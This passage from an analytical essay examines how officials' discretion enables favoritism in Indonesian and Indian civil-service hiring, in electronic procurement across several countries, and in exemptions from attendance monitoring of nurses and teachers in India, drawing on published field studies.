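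This is especially likely when the interview follows an exam that has already removed most candidates. Indonesia's finalists are the top scorers on the basic test, so their scores on it will tend to be close together and do little to separate them, while interviewers can still give scores across the whole scale.

With more candidates, the comparison can use standard deviations instead of gaps. If the standard deviation is 4 points for exam scores and 20 for interview scores, the exam contributes 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 and the interview 0.3 × 20 = 6. By this rough measure, the interview has about two-thirds of the influence with only 30% of the weight. An agency could correct for this by rescaling both sets of scores to have the same spread before adding them. That would limit how far an extreme mark could move a candidate, but the interviewers could still put their favorite first.

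*Hasil Integrasi SKD dan SKB (Rincian) Pengadaan CPNS 2021* (2022) gives one candidate's results for a post at BKN, Indonesia's civil service agency. The interview made up 25 percent of the field score and the computer test 75 percent. The candidate scored 52 on the computer test and 97.15 in the interview, so the interview supplied 24.3 of the 63.3 points in the field score, or 38 percent. This is not a sign of anything improper. If the interviewers gave everyone about 97, the interview made no difference to who won, but one candidate's results are not enough to tell whether they did.

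The education ministry has since reduced the weight of the parts of lecturer selection that examiners judge. In 2023, the interview and the teaching test each made up 20 percent of the field score, according to Kemendikbudristek's *Daftar Peserta dan Jadwal Pelaksanaan SKB Tambahan CPNS Kemdikbudristek*. Kemendikbudristek's *Seleksi Penerimaan Calon Pegawai Negeri Sipil (CPNS)* (2024), which sets the rules for a round with 10,395 lecturer posts, cut each to 10 percent, the most the 2024 regulation allows for an interview.

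The table applies these rules to the same assumed gaps, with one candidate 5 points ahead on every computer test and 55 behind on every judged part. It also assumes that all scores are out of 100 and that the field stage is worth 60 percent of the total.

| Rule | Weight of judged parts in final score | Value of the 5-point exam lead | Value of the 55-point judged lead | Judged gap needed to reverse the exam |
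|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sari's example | 30% | 3.5 | 16.5 | 11.7 |
| Lecturers, 2023 | 24% | 3.8 | 13.2 | 15.8 |
| BKN post, 2021 | 15% | 4.25 | 8.25 | 28.3 |
| Lecturers, 2024 | 12% | 4.4 | 6.6 | 36.7 |
| Interview only, at the 2024 maximum | 6% | 4.7 | 3.3 | 78.3 |

The 2024 change makes manipulation more conspicuous. Assessors who want to reverse a five-point lead now need a gap of 37 points on both judged parts, up from 16. But a gap as large as the one in Sari's example would still decide the result.

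The judged parts can also eliminate a candidate. In 2023, the interview and the teaching test each had a pass mark of 12.5 out of 25. The 2024 rules kept the pass mark only for the teaching test. That test has five items, which suggests that each is scored from one to five. On that scale, an assessor could fail a candidate by giving three 2s and two 3s, a total of 12, which would look like an ordinary weak performance. With one post and three finalists, a university would have to fail only two people to be sure of appointing the third.

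This seems to be the largest remaining gap in the lecturer rules, and halving the weights did not narrow it. The 2024 timetable allowed three days for objections to the final result, but the same document calls the selection committee's decisions absolute, which may discourage candidates from objecting to a teaching mark.

### India's decision to drop the interview

India's central government went further and ended interviews for its junior posts. Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for this in his Independence Day speech of August 2015, arguing that poor families felt they needed someone with influence to get a relative through an interview. The change took effect on 1 January 2016 for Group C and non-gazetted Group B posts, which include most clerical and junior supervisory jobs, but the government kept interviews for senior posts.

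Departments could still hold skill and physical tests, such as those for typists or police constables, but only on a pass-or-fail basis. The marks no longer count towards the ranking. This removes the problem of effective weight, because a high typing mark cannot lift a favorite above someone with a better exam score. Examiners can still fail people, as in Indonesia's teaching test. That power is probably less dangerous in a typing test, where anyone can count the words, than in a test of how well someone teaches.

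It is hard to tell how much corruption the policy prevented. All of these posts lost their interviews on the same day, so there are no similar central posts with interviews to serve as a comparison, as the paper-based schools did in Indonesia. One could compare recruits from before and after 2016, but the number of applicants and the exams also changed over that period. The strongest argument for the policy may be that a short interview for a clerk's job reveals little, so the government lost little by ending it. That argument does not obviously apply to lecturers.

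### Hiring by rule and hiring by discretion

Researchers in other countries have studied discretionary hiring more directly. For some years, Mexican schools received some new teachers through a standardized exam and others through a discretionary process in which the teachers' union had a large say, which allows a fairly clean comparison. Estrada (2019), in *Rules versus Discretion in Public Service*, found that students learned more from the teachers hired by exam. Measuring student learning addresses the objection that exams simply select people who are good at tests.

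In *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (2020), Colonnelli, Prem and Teso studied very close local elections in Brazil, using records of all public employees from 1997 to 2014. Supporters of a party that narrowly wins should be much like supporters of one that narrowly loses, so any difference in who then gets a public job probably comes from the political connection. They found that the connection made a large difference for both frontline workers and bureaucrats, and led governments to select less competent people.

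Selling jobs does not always lower the quality of the people hired. In *Jobs for Sale*, Weaver (2021) studied a health bureaucracy in a developing country where new supervisors paid bribes averaging 17 months' salary. Their observable quality was about the same as that of the people a merit-based process would have chosen. Weaver argues that selling to the highest bidder happened to select capable people because wealthier applicants for these jobs also tended to be better qualified. The results were poor for jobs where wealth and quality did not go together.

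This finding is evidence against the assumption that most people who buy a result could not have earned it. But I don't find it very reassuring in the lecturer case, because a university that prefers its own staff is selecting on affiliation, and strong outsiders could not have won a post by paying more. The bribes are also harmful in themselves, because they exclude good applicants who cannot pay and give an official who has spent 17 months' salary on a post a reason to recover the money from the public.

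All three studies compare hiring systems, or people with and without connections. They give good reason to worry about unlimited discretion, but none tests what happens when a government adds a small interview to an otherwise strict exam, so we can't tell from them whether an interview worth 6 percent does more harm than good.

### What the exam misses

One argument for keeping some judgment is that the computer test doesn't measure everything the job requires. Under the 2021 hiring regulation, on peraturan.go.id (2021), the field stage should measure the knowledge, skills and behavior a person needs to perform well in a particular job. In 2024, the computer part of that stage for lecturers covered university ethics and duties, English, reasoning and psychological traits, but not the subject the candidate would teach. Candidates in chemistry and history could sit much the same test without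 having to explain anything to a class.

The ministry could write a separate exam for each discipline, but this would be expensive and still wouldn't show whether someone can teach. The 20-minute teaching test is the only time anyone watches the candidate do the job. If the ministry removed it, Santa's university could no longer use it to favor insiders, but it would also have no way to screen out candidates who have excellent reasoning scores but can't give a coherent lecture.

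Exams also reward preparation that has little to do with the work. Simandjorang and Kurniawan observe that the CAT encourages applicants to drill practice questions, and that companies have formed to sell them training. They believe many successful candidates have practiced this kind of question. They want recruitment to better measure integrity, technical skill and social suitability, with the field stage as the main instrument and certified interviewers. I find their diagnosis more convincing than their remedy. Certification might make interviewers more competent, but a university's assessors would still have just as much reason to favor a colleague.

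*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) also provides some evidence on whether people who overrule a test know something that it misses. It studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test sorted applicants into green, yellow and red, and managers remained free to hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Managers who made more of these exceptions ended up with hires who left sooner on average. If they had made the exceptions because they had noticed something important, their staff should have been at least as good as those of other managers.

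These managers worked for private companies and had no obvious reason to take bribes, so the result suggests that ordinary bias and error can make overrides harmful even without corruption. But the study measured success by how long people stayed in the job, and a manager may reasonably care about other things. It is also easier to predict from a test how someone will do in a high-turnover service job than in a university teaching career. The study is better evidence against letting interviewers overrule a relevant test than against watching a lecturer teach, since the Indonesian test is not designed to measure teaching.

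The ministry could keep the teaching test and reduce favoritism by having lecturers from another university mark it. In 2024, candidates gave their lessons by video conference, so the ministry could record the lessons and send them to assessors elsewhere at little expense. It could also hide which candidates already worked at the hiring university, though assessors might recognize some of them by their faces or academic specialties.

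But outsiders are not always honest. In the school exams, district governments randomly assigned teachers from other schools to supervise, and cheating was still common at a third of schools before the exams moved to computers. Those teachers worked in the same district and answered to a local government that wanted high scores. Assessors from another university would have the same problem if they expected their colleagues to need a favor in the next round.

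## Human evaluation of bids in electronic procurement

Electronic procurement, like hiring lecturers, can be only partly automated. Software can reliably rank bids for a road by price, but somebody has to judge whether the lowest bidder can build it. Officials of the buying agency usually make that judgment.

### What officials decide in an online tender

Suppose a district wants to resurface ten kilometers of road. Before contractors hear about the job, officials estimate its cost, write the specifications and choose a procurement method. They may hold an open tender, invite only firms on an approved list, or buy directly from one firm. If they use a list and leave a contractor off it, they never have to find a reason to reject that contractor's bid.

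In electronic procurement, software publishes the notice, provides the tender documents, records when each bid arrives and keeps prices sealed until the opening. It also rejects late bids, even if the bidder is related to an official. A committee then reads the bidders' papers and decides who qualifies. If the committee disqualifies a bidder, the software leaves that bidder's price out of the comparison. It ranks the remaining prices, and in a lowest-price tender there is little left to decide.

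Officials can still undo the result of an electronic tender. They may cancel it on the grounds that every price was too high or the budget has changed, and sometimes that is true. But if a rival of the favored firm has won, cancelling also gives the favored firm a second attempt, this time knowing roughly what the rival will bid. The rival may complain, and the outcome then depends on who hears the complaint. Once the work begins, an engineer has to inspect it, approve any extras and authorize payment, so a favored firm can bid very low and recover the money later.

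A corrupt official needs power over only one stage of a tender. If a government takes away his control over who submits a bid, he can use the qualification check or the final inspection instead. People who can hack the portal don't need any of these powers. Albania appointed an AI "minister" in 2025 to take over tender decisions, but in most countries a committee still makes them.

### Disqualification in Uttar Pradesh

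Some of the most detailed evidence on how officials use technical disqualification predates e-procurement. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues examined a random sample of 188 road contracts that the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh issued on paper between 2001 and 2005. In 95 percent of them, officials evaluated only one firm's price. (The 2014 working paper version gives the sample as 190 contracts, up to 2006.)

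| Number of bidders | Contracts | Nobody disqualified | All but one disqualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 155 | – |
| 2 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 188 | 164 | 24 |

Disqualification doesn't explain most of that 95 percent. In 155 cases only one firm bid, so the engineers had nobody else to reject. Rivals may have stayed away because of threats, a deal between firms, or the job's small size and remote location. But when several firms bid, the engineers disqualified all but one in 24 of 33 cases.

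The 14 tenders with three or more bidders are stronger evidence than the two-bidder tenders. The sample contains only contracts that somebody won, so if the engineers disqualified anyone in a two-bidder tender, exactly one firm had to be left. In the larger tenders, they could have rejected one weak firm and compared the prices of the others, but they never did. They accepted everyone four times and rejected all but one firm ten times. If each firm had an independent 50% chance of qualifying, the probability that all 14 tenders would end in one of these two ways would be about three in a million.

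Firms' chances of passing are not really independent, since a demanding specification might exclude several at once. Even so, an honest check would sometimes exclude just one firm out of four. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with corrupt officials enforcing a desired winner. That seems fair, although 14 tenders in one state cannot show how common the practice was across India.

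The Indian states that later went online kept the same rules for qualifying, but their portals hid bidders' names and prices until the technical check was over. This should make it harder to disqualify a firm for bidding low or for being an outsider. Officials may still be able to tell who is bidding, because the documents that prove a firm's equipment and past projects may well identify it. A favored bidder can also tell the engineer which bid is his.

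### Moving tenders online in India and Indonesia

Lewis-Faupel and colleagues also measured the effects of e-procurement. Nine of the 27 Indian states and territories in their data adopted it between 2004 and 2009. Indonesia's public works ministry introduced it at its Jakarta headquarters in 2004, then gradually extended it to 33 provincial offices. Because adoption was staggered, the researchers could compare places that had switched with places still using paper, much as Berkhout and colleagues did with schools. They had data on more than 20,000 Indian contracts and 14,000 Indonesian tenders.

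Indonesian officials could still use paper bidding for some projects after their province had switched to electronic procurement. If they kept the most corrupt projects on paper, a direct comparison of paper and electronic projects would make the electronic system look better than it was. The researchers therefore based their estimates on when the system became available in each province.

Electronic procurement did not lead to a significant fall in prices in India or Indonesia. For India, the data rule out a saving of more than about 3 percent of the contract value. The Indonesian data are less conclusive, and savings of up to 6.6 percent on consulting contracts and 14.1 percent on construction contracts remain possible.

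The winners changed under electronic procurement. In India, the share of contracts that went to firms from the same district fell by 11 percentage points, from about 58 percent. For Indonesian consulting contracts, the share that went to firms from the same province fell by 23 points, from 65 percent, though this estimate is less certain. Indonesian construction contracts showed no clear change, probably because moving heavy equipment between provinces costs much more than moving engineers.

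Finished roads in India also got better. Retired engineers from other states inspect a random selection of roads, and under e-procurement the share of finished roads that passed their first inspection rose by 12 percentage points, from 83 percent. This result covers 1,783 packages of road work. Quality did not improve significantly across all 11,350 inspected packages, most of which were unfinished. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues suggest that unfinished roads are harder to grade. That is plausible, but the evidence of better quality still comes from a small part of the data.

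In Indonesia, the share of construction projects that finished late fell by 16 percentage points, from 96 percent. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues found this drop significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than researchers usually require. The average overrun in Indonesia did not shrink, and projects in India were as late as before.

Much of the improvement in Indian road quality seems to come from e-procurement shifting contracts toward better contractors, rather than from the same firms doing better work. The researchers estimated each contractor's usual quality and found that this shift was large enough to account for between half and four-fifths of the gain.

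The number of bids did not rise in either country. In Indonesia, the number of firms that registered interest in a construction job more than doubled, but the number that bid stayed about the same. The newcomers may have read the documents and found that the job did not suit them, or decided that the contest was not worth entering while the same officials judged who qualified. The main results do not show whether disqualifications became rarer after the switch, so we cannot tell from them how much the engineers' discretion limited the reform's effect. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues leave open whether changing how officials choose among bidders would bring larger gains.

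### Bangladesh's disputed success

Studies of Bangladesh seem to disagree more sharply. The country launched its national system, e-GP, in June 2011. According to *Effect of Electronic Public Procurement* (Abdallah, 2015), local politics often decided who could compete under the old system, and firms without political ties came under pressure not to bid.

The favorable evidence comes from comparing electronic tenders with paper ones. *Introducing E-Procurement in Bangladesh*, a World Bank evaluation by Blum, Datta and colleagues (2023), matched similar contracts from the same agencies and years between 2011 and 2016. Electronic tenders attracted about two more bidders, and the chance of only one bidder was 8 to 14 percentage points lower. Firms offered discounts that were 7 to 8 points larger, and agencies processed each tender 16 to 19 days faster. The International Growth Centre's *E-procurement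 in Bangladesh* describes a similar result from Abdallah's research on one agency, where the ratio of price to cost fell by at least 10 percent.

*e-Government Procurement in Bangladesh* (Islam, Rahman and Alam, 2023), a study by the anti-corruption organization Transparency International Bangladesh, covers 455,633 contracts from the public portal, dating from January 2012 to February 2023. One in five contracts had a single bidder, and among open tenders it was one in four. The top 5 percent of contractors won 18 percent of the business in 2013 and 32 percent in 2021.

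The World Bank estimate and the figures from Islam and colleagues can both be right, because an electronic system can improve on paper and still leave many tenders uncontested. Islam and colleagues had no paper tenders to compare with, so their figures show how much competition there was, not whether e-GP increased it. About 21 percent of the electronic contracts in 2016 had a single bidder. If the World Bank estimate applied to that year, 29 to 35 percent of similar paper contracts would have had a single bidder.

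A rule change may also explain part of the difference. The World Bank data end in 2016, and in December of that year the government began requiring the rejection of any bid in an open works tender that was more than 10 percent above or below the official cost estimate. Suppose the estimate is 100 and a firm could build the road for 80. The lowest it can now bid without being rejected is 90, but the agency does not publish the estimate. If the firm guesses that the estimate is 98 and bids 88.2, it loses to a rival that bought the figure from someone in the office and bid exactly 90.

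The rule took away officials' discretion over unusually low bids, but it also gave them secret estimates that they could sell. According to Islam and colleagues, bidders use unfair means to get these estimates. The average number of bids in an open tender fell from 4.3 in 2016 to 2.8 in 2019.

Islam and colleagues blame the same rule for the popularity of the limited tendering method, which accounts for 43 percent of contracts. Under this method, the agency discloses the estimate, bids for works must stay within 5 percent of it, and a lottery decides between equal bids. These tenders drew 48 bids on average, against 3.5 for open ones. But if dozens of firms bid the lowest permitted price, they are entering a lottery rather than competing. The lottery does at least take the choice of winner away from officials.

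The law reserves limited tendering partly for specialized work. Most of the contracts awarded this way were for repairs and ordinary construction, so Islam and colleagues argue that agencies misuse the method. Their evidence is not conclusive, because the law also allows limited tendering for small jobs where evaluating many bids would cost too much. But the case shows that officials have considerable discretion in choosing the method, before the portal receives any bids.

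Agencies handle some of the most valuable contracts outside the e-GP portal. Islam and colleagues put e-GP's coverage at 20 to 35 percent of government procurement, and nearly all the contracts on it were worth less than 250 million taka, a little over $2 million. Transparency International Bangladesh's *E-GP in Bangladesh* (2025) extends the data to 2024, by which time the largest contract on the platform was worth 8.81 billion taka. Agencies handled every larger contract elsewhere, so an official who wants to sell a very large one may be able to avoid the electronic system entirely.

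The 2025 analysis also found that the top 5 percent of contractors won 61 percent of the contract value in the ten largest ministries. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 32 percent, which covered one year across all ministries. Big firms may win big contracts on merit, so a high share does not prove corruption. The effect of political change is more suspicious. After Chattogram got a new mayor, the city corporation's ten leading contractors were all different.

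Differences between neighboring agencies also suggest that the software does not determine how competitive a tender is. In data from Islam and colleagues, 55 percent of contracts in Dhaka South City Corporation had a single bidder, compared with 8 percent in Dhaka North, although both corporations use the same portal under the same national law. The difference must come from the people who run the tenders, the firms that bid, or the kind of work each corporation buys.

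Blum and colleagues report favorable results but warn that poor performance and corruption may have moved to the period after the award, when agencies still managed contracts mostly on paper. For example, an agency that gets an 8 percent discount gains little if an inspector lets the builder use 10 percent less asphalt.

### Collusion among bidders

Receiving only one bid for a tender does not show that an official did anything wrong. Firms can agree among themselves whose turn it is to win, and the others stay away or deliberately bid too high. The committee awards the contract to the lowest bidder, as the rules require. An auditor has no override to examine, and the losing firms have no reason to complain because they are waiting for their turn.

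Suppose four firms could each build a road for 90, including a normal profit. They agree that one will bid 110 and the others at least 115. The government receives four bids but still pays 20 too much. Indonesia's public works ministry had to repeat any tender that attracted fewer than three bids, but a cartel of this size could easily have met that minimum.

Firms can also legally avoid competing with each other. Transparency International Bangladesh found that leading contractors won five times as much through joint ventures as individually, and identified nine major networks of firms in the roads department. Joint ventures are a normal way to pool equipment for a large job, but firms that bid together do not bid against each other. If the largest firms in a market keep forming partnerships, there may be no one left to compete with them.

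Collusion among bidders can make an official's discretion more valuable. When firms delivered their bids to an office, a cartel could post men at the door to stop outsiders who refused to join it. An online portal removes that option, so the cartel may need an engineer to disqualify the outsiders instead. In the condition for a corrupt deal, this raises V, the amount that Anton's rivals gain if the engineer rejects his bid. A reform that lets Anton submit a bid can therefore increase the bribes offered when bids are evaluated.

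The two problems need different remedies. A complaints procedure can work against a corrupt disqualification, because Anton knows he has lost and wants the contract. It does much less against a cartel whose members are all content. Investigators are more likely to find one by looking at many tenders together, for example to see whether the same firms take turns winning. Replacing the evaluation committee with software would stop an engineer from protecting the cartel, but a cartel that faced no outside bidders could carry on as before.

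### Ukraine's Prozorro and public scrutiny of disqualification

Ukraine made disqualification easier to see by changing when it happens. Its electronic system, Prozorro, became compulsory for public buyers in 2016. In an ordinary tender, firms competed on price in an online auction. The buyer then checked the lowest bidder's documents and moved on to the next firm only if it disqualified that bidder. For contracts above the value thresholds in European Union rules, buyers checked firms' qualifications before the auction.

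Suppose Anton bids 90, another firm bids 94 and the official's favorite bids 100. To give the favorite the contract, the official has to disqualify two cheaper firms after everyone has seen the prices, and the record shows that this cost the public 10. If the technical check comes first, as in the Indian road program, Anton's price may stay sealed after he is disqualified, so nobody learns what it cost to reject him.

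A drawback of this order is that the official knows exactly which firms he would have to disqualify for his favorite to win, whereas an engineer who cannot see prices might disqualify the wrong one. Hiding the prices works well as long as nobody leaks them to the engineer. If the official can see them, the process works only when someone monitors his decisions and can act on what they find.

In Ukraine, a disqualified firm could appeal to the Antimonopoly Committee, a national body outside the buying agency that could make the buyer reverse its decision. The public could read the bids, the buyer's reasons and the complaints online. Transparency International Ukraine set up Dozorro, a monitoring platform where firms and citizens comment on tenders and civic groups examine suspicious ones. These groups cannot overturn an award, but they can report it to state auditors and the police or press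 the buyer to explain it.

Buyers could still reject a firm over trivial faults in its papers. A change to the law that took effect in 2020 made this harder by requiring buyers to give firms 24 hours to correct certain mistakes before disqualifying them. An official who planned to reject Anton over a missing certificate would have to ask him for it first.

None of this removes discretion, because the buyer still judges whether the papers are adequate and the Antimonopoly Committee still judges whether the buyer decided properly. Scrutiny is also less effective against some abuses. If officials write a specification that only one firm can meet, no cheaper bid comes in, so there is no disqualification to notice.

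Complaints have drawbacks too. Ukrainian firms pay a fee to file one, which discourages frivolous objections but may also deter firms from contesting small contracts. And if a complaint holds up an award, a bidder with no hope of winning could extort money, as a corrupt official might, by offering to withdraw it.

Monitors' findings are also a poor guide to how often disqualifications are corrupt, because civic groups choose tenders that already look suspicious. A rise in complaints is just as hard to interpret, since firms may complain more when officials behave worse or when firms start to believe that complaining works. Having independent engineers review a random sample of disqualifications would provide much better evidence.

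### Whether officials should have less discretion

The obvious response to corrupt evaluation is to give officials less to decide, and some good evidence from Hungary supports it. Public buyers there could avoid an open auction and choose which firms to invite if their own estimate of a contract's cost was below a set limit. In *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, Szucs (2017) found that suspiciously many estimates fell just below the limit, and that greater discretion led to higher prices and less productive contractors.

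The Italian evidence is more mixed. *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2020) used confidential records of firms and officials investigated for corruption. Discretionary tenders were associated with corruption when officials invited fewer bidders than the rules required or judged bids on criteria other than price. Officials under investigation chose these procedures more often than other officials did, but administrations with at least one such official used them less often overall.

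One explanation is that superiors were already limiting discretion in the offices where they expected corruption. If so, a general ban would have mainly affected offices with a better reputation. But the records miss any corruption that nobody investigated.

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, in which giving purchasing officers more freedom saved money. The experiment was run with the provincial government and involved 600 officers who buy goods such as printer paper and cleaning products. Normally, the Accountant General's office must approve each purchase before the supplier gets paid. Its staff can ask for more documents, and their power comes mainly from their ability to delay approval.

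The researchers randomly divided the officers into four groups. One group received 100,000 rupees, about $1,000, to spend without prior approval, and a checklist that limited which documents the monitors could demand. A second group could win prizes worth half a month's to two months' salary for getting good value. A third group got both, and the fourth got neither.

Officers in different offices often paid very different prices for the same item, so the researchers recorded the exact features of the items in more than 21,000 purchases. Giving officers autonomy reduced the price of comparable goods by 9 percent without reducing quality. The prizes alone reduced it by 3 percent, which could have been due to chance.

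The results depended on the monitors. Some offices of the Accountant General held back many approvals until the end of the fiscal year, when an officer's budget was about to lapse. Autonomy cut prices by up to 20 percent under the offices that did this most, but made no difference under those that approved purchases promptly. The prizes cut prices by 6 percent under prompt monitors and had no effect under slow ones. An officer has little to gain from looking for a better deal if the monitor is keeping the price high.

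The checklist gave purchasing officers more freedom by taking discretion away from their monitors, and auditors could still examine the purchases after the year ended, so the experiment does not support discretion in general. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the experiment, recommends combining greater autonomy with rigorous checks afterwards. This approach suits printer paper, whose price anyone can look up, but it is riskier for a road, because an auditor who finds a year later that the wrong firm won cannot easily give the job to another one.

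Still, the experiment shows that a check on officials can cost more than it saves. Indonesia had a far worse example under President Suharto, who in 1980 created a body called Team 10 to control large government purchases. The ministers and senior officials on it reported directly to him. The body became a way of distributing patronage. *Institutional Reforms and Political Context* (Buehler, Greif and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that Team 10 awarded $60 billion in contracts to supporters of the regime over eight years.

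Electoral competition has not simply solved this problem since Suharto fell. Buehler and colleagues found that Indonesian local governments with more political competition were more likely to adopt practices such as electronic catalogs, but their procurement staff also perceived more corruption. This is only a correlation, and staff may notice or report corruption more readily where politics is competitive.

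Whether strict rules help may depend on who would otherwise decide. Bosio, Djankov and colleagues (2020), in *Public Procurement in Law and Practice*, compared procurement laws and results in 187 countries. Stricter laws were associated with better results only where the public sector had low capacity. They argue that strict laws do harm in countries with capable administrations by preventing good officials from using their judgment. This comparison is suggestive at best because countries differ in many other ways.

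The World Bank's *What we've been reading about rules and discretion in public procurement* summarizes research on 16 million purchases in Russia, where individual officials and their organizations accounted for over 40 percent of the variation in quality-adjusted prices. A common policy favoring domestic suppliers in bidding greatly improved results, but only when ineffective officials carried it out.

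Punjab seems not to fit this pattern, because officers with more autonomy got better prices even though few people would call its government high-capacity. The difference is probably that the experiment freed officers from other officials who could decide for themselves when a file was complete, rather than from a fixed rule. Bosio and colleagues' result is a reason to prefer rules where officials are weak, but it does not imply that a weak official will do better when another weak official checks him.

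The same distinction applies to technical disqualification. An engineer has little discretion to sell for bribes when the tender requires a firm to own two paving machines and to have built at least five kilometers of road. He has a lot when it requires only "adequate" experience, and a second official who reviews his opinion may have as much. But the precise criteria would exclude a capable new firm that has built only four kilometers, and admit an old one that has built fifty badly. Officials can also still write precise criteria to favor a particular firm.

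## Exemptions from automated monitoring and identity checks

Even a precise rule can lose its effect if officials are free to grant exemptions from it. The machine can keep producing accurate records while fewer and fewer of them have consequences. Studies of attendance monitoring in India show how this happens. India's fingerprint checks for subsidized food also carry the opposite danger, that a family may go hungry if nobody grants an exemption.

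### The nurses of Udaipur

In Udaipur, a poor rural district of Rajasthan, government nurses staff small village health posts. Surveyors who visited the posts weekly for over a year found them closed 56 percent of the time, and the nurse was working elsewhere in the area in only 12 percent of those cases. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes an experiment in which the district health administration and a local charity, Seva Mandir, tried to get the nurses to come to work.

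Seva Mandir fixed a register to the wall of each post and supplied a password-protected machine, locked in a case, that stamped the date and time. The nurse had to sign and stamp the register at 9 a.m., around midday and at 3 p.m. At 33 randomly chosen single-nurse posts, Seva Mandir monitored attendance on Mondays, when the district required every nurse to be at her post. Another 39 posts served as a comparison. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month was supposed to lose pay for each absence. If she missed more than half in a second month, the administration was supposed to suspend her.

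Some absences counted as attendance. A nurse could write in the register that she had been at an official meeting or doing survey work in the villages, and her supervisor at a larger health center was supposed to confirm it. Seva Mandir could not check these "exempt days" itself, because only the health centers knew where they had sent their nurses. The health centers also paid the nurses and made any deductions.

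The researchers measured attendance through surprise visits, so their results did not depend on the stamps. From May to October 2006, the monitored nurses at single-nurse posts were present 59 percent of the time on monitored days, compared with 30 percent in the comparison group. From November to the following June, both groups were present 43 percent of the time. By July 2007, the monitored nurses were present about 25 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent in the comparison group. The early gap on Mondays is imprecise, partly because nobody made surprise visits to the comparison posts before September 2006. But the early gap across all days of the week was 24 points and more precise, so the program almost certainly worked at first.

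In the official records for February 2006, the monitored nurse at two-nurse posts was present for at least half the day on about 55 percent of monitored days, absent on almost 20 percent and exempt on about 17 percent. Machine problems accounted for another 3 percent, and ordinary leave for most of the rest. Attendance later fell, but exempt days and machine problems made up the difference, so recorded absence did not rise. Very few nurses lost pay in the later months. Single-nurse posts followed the same pattern, even though the district had supposedly kept Mondays free of meetings and field work.

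A few exemptions can cancel a penalty of this kind. In a month with four Mondays, a nurse who comes to work on only one of them has missed three and loses three days' pay. If her supervisor accepts one of the three absences as survey work, she has missed exactly half and loses nothing, even though the stamps correctly show that she came once.

Some nurses also broke their machines, a few of which looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp, and she could delay the replacement by staying away from her post. Seva Mandir responded in September 2007 by requiring nurses to bring broken machines to a nearby office and collect them within three days. It had no similar remedy for exempt days, because supervisors decided which days were exempt.

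Banerjee and colleagues asked for the supervisors' lists of exempt days, but the officials would not share them. The researchers could confirm that the number of official meetings had not gone up. The nurses were instead reporting more field work, such as surveys and immunization, which nobody could verify. Excuses that the head of the district health administration had ruled out also reappeared in the registers. Either the supervisors were supplying the excuses or they were accepting ones the nurses had made up.

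This is evidence that administrators undermined a rule, but not that anyone paid them to. The researchers suggest that health officials could not refuse a scheme the district head wanted, but the nurses were pressing them to end it. Generous exemptions let the officials comply on paper. Since nobody had openly broken a rule, the district head had no grounds for disciplining them. Patients did not press the officials to keep the nurses at work either. So few patients came to the posts, even when the nurses were there, that few people would have noticed the decline.

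J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary from the research network behind the experiment, concludes that supervisors quickly undermine incentives if they have any discretion over how to apply them. That is a little too strong, because the same officials might have found another way to let the nurses off, such as by never making the deductions.

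### Teachers paid by formula

Seva Mandir had more success with attendance at its own village schools in the same district. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) compared 57 single-teacher schools that received a camera with a tamper-proof clock to 56 that did not. A student photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The day counted if the photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children.

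A teacher with a camera who worked d days in a month earned, in rupees,

500 + 50 × max(0, d − 10).

A teacher who worked 20 days therefore earned 1,000 rupees, the same as the flat monthly wage at the comparison schools. Over 30 months, the teachers with cameras were absent 21 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the others. Four years after the program began, attendance was still higher in the camera schools, at 72 percent compared with 61 percent.

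These teachers had exemptions too. The payment formula automatically counted holidays and training days, about three a month, as days worked. If a camera failed, the teacher had to call a hotline within 48 hours, and Seva Mandir sent someone to replace it and credited the missing day. An outsider could have checked these exemptions against a calendar, a training list or a broken camera, and no local supervisor had to decide whether a teacher's excuse was good enough.

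The formula was also fairly hard to cheat. The researchers compared the photographs with 1,337 surprise visits, and the two agreed 80 percent of the time. In 7 percent of cases, the visitor found the school closed on a day that counted for pay, usually because the teacher had left in the middle of the day. In another 13 percent, the school was open but the photographs did not qualify, often because they were taken less than five hours apart.

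Under the strict rules, teachers could lose pay even if they had good excuses. One who fell ill for two weeks could lose several hundred rupees, although no one earned less than 500. A supervisor could have made an exception, but other teachers would then have had a reason to ask for one.

The two programs differed in more than their exemptions, so comparing them does not isolate the exemptions' effect. The teachers had short contracts with a charity that wanted the program to succeed, and many other people were qualified for their jobs. Most of the nurses had permanent government posts. The two-nurse posts offer some evidence on how much job security mattered, because the nurses whom Seva Mandir monitored there were on yearly contracts. The program's effect on them lasted longer, perhaps because their jobs were less secure, but it had also disappeared by the end of the study.

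### Exemptions that the state could see in Karnataka

A larger program in the southern state of Karnataka suggests that secrecy was not the only problem in Udaipur. The state gave fingerprint readers to 140 of 322 rural health centers, chosen at random, and the centers sent the readings daily to an office in the capital. Dhaliwal and Hanna (2017), in *The devil is in the details*, found that medical staff at these centers were present 14.7 percent more often, an increase of about five and a half percentage points over the 37 percent attendance at the other centers. Nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians accounted for the whole increase, while doctors came no more often than before.

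The state had tried to ration exemptions. Each month, a doctor could claim up to five days for work outside the center, a staff nurse up to two, and other staff up to three. The doctor approved all of these, including his own. Anything beyond the quota needed approval from a sub-district health officer, and the state repeatedly told these officers to grant it rarely. They approved almost every request, refusing only occasionally, when a junior employee had been missing for weeks or had done something equally blatant.

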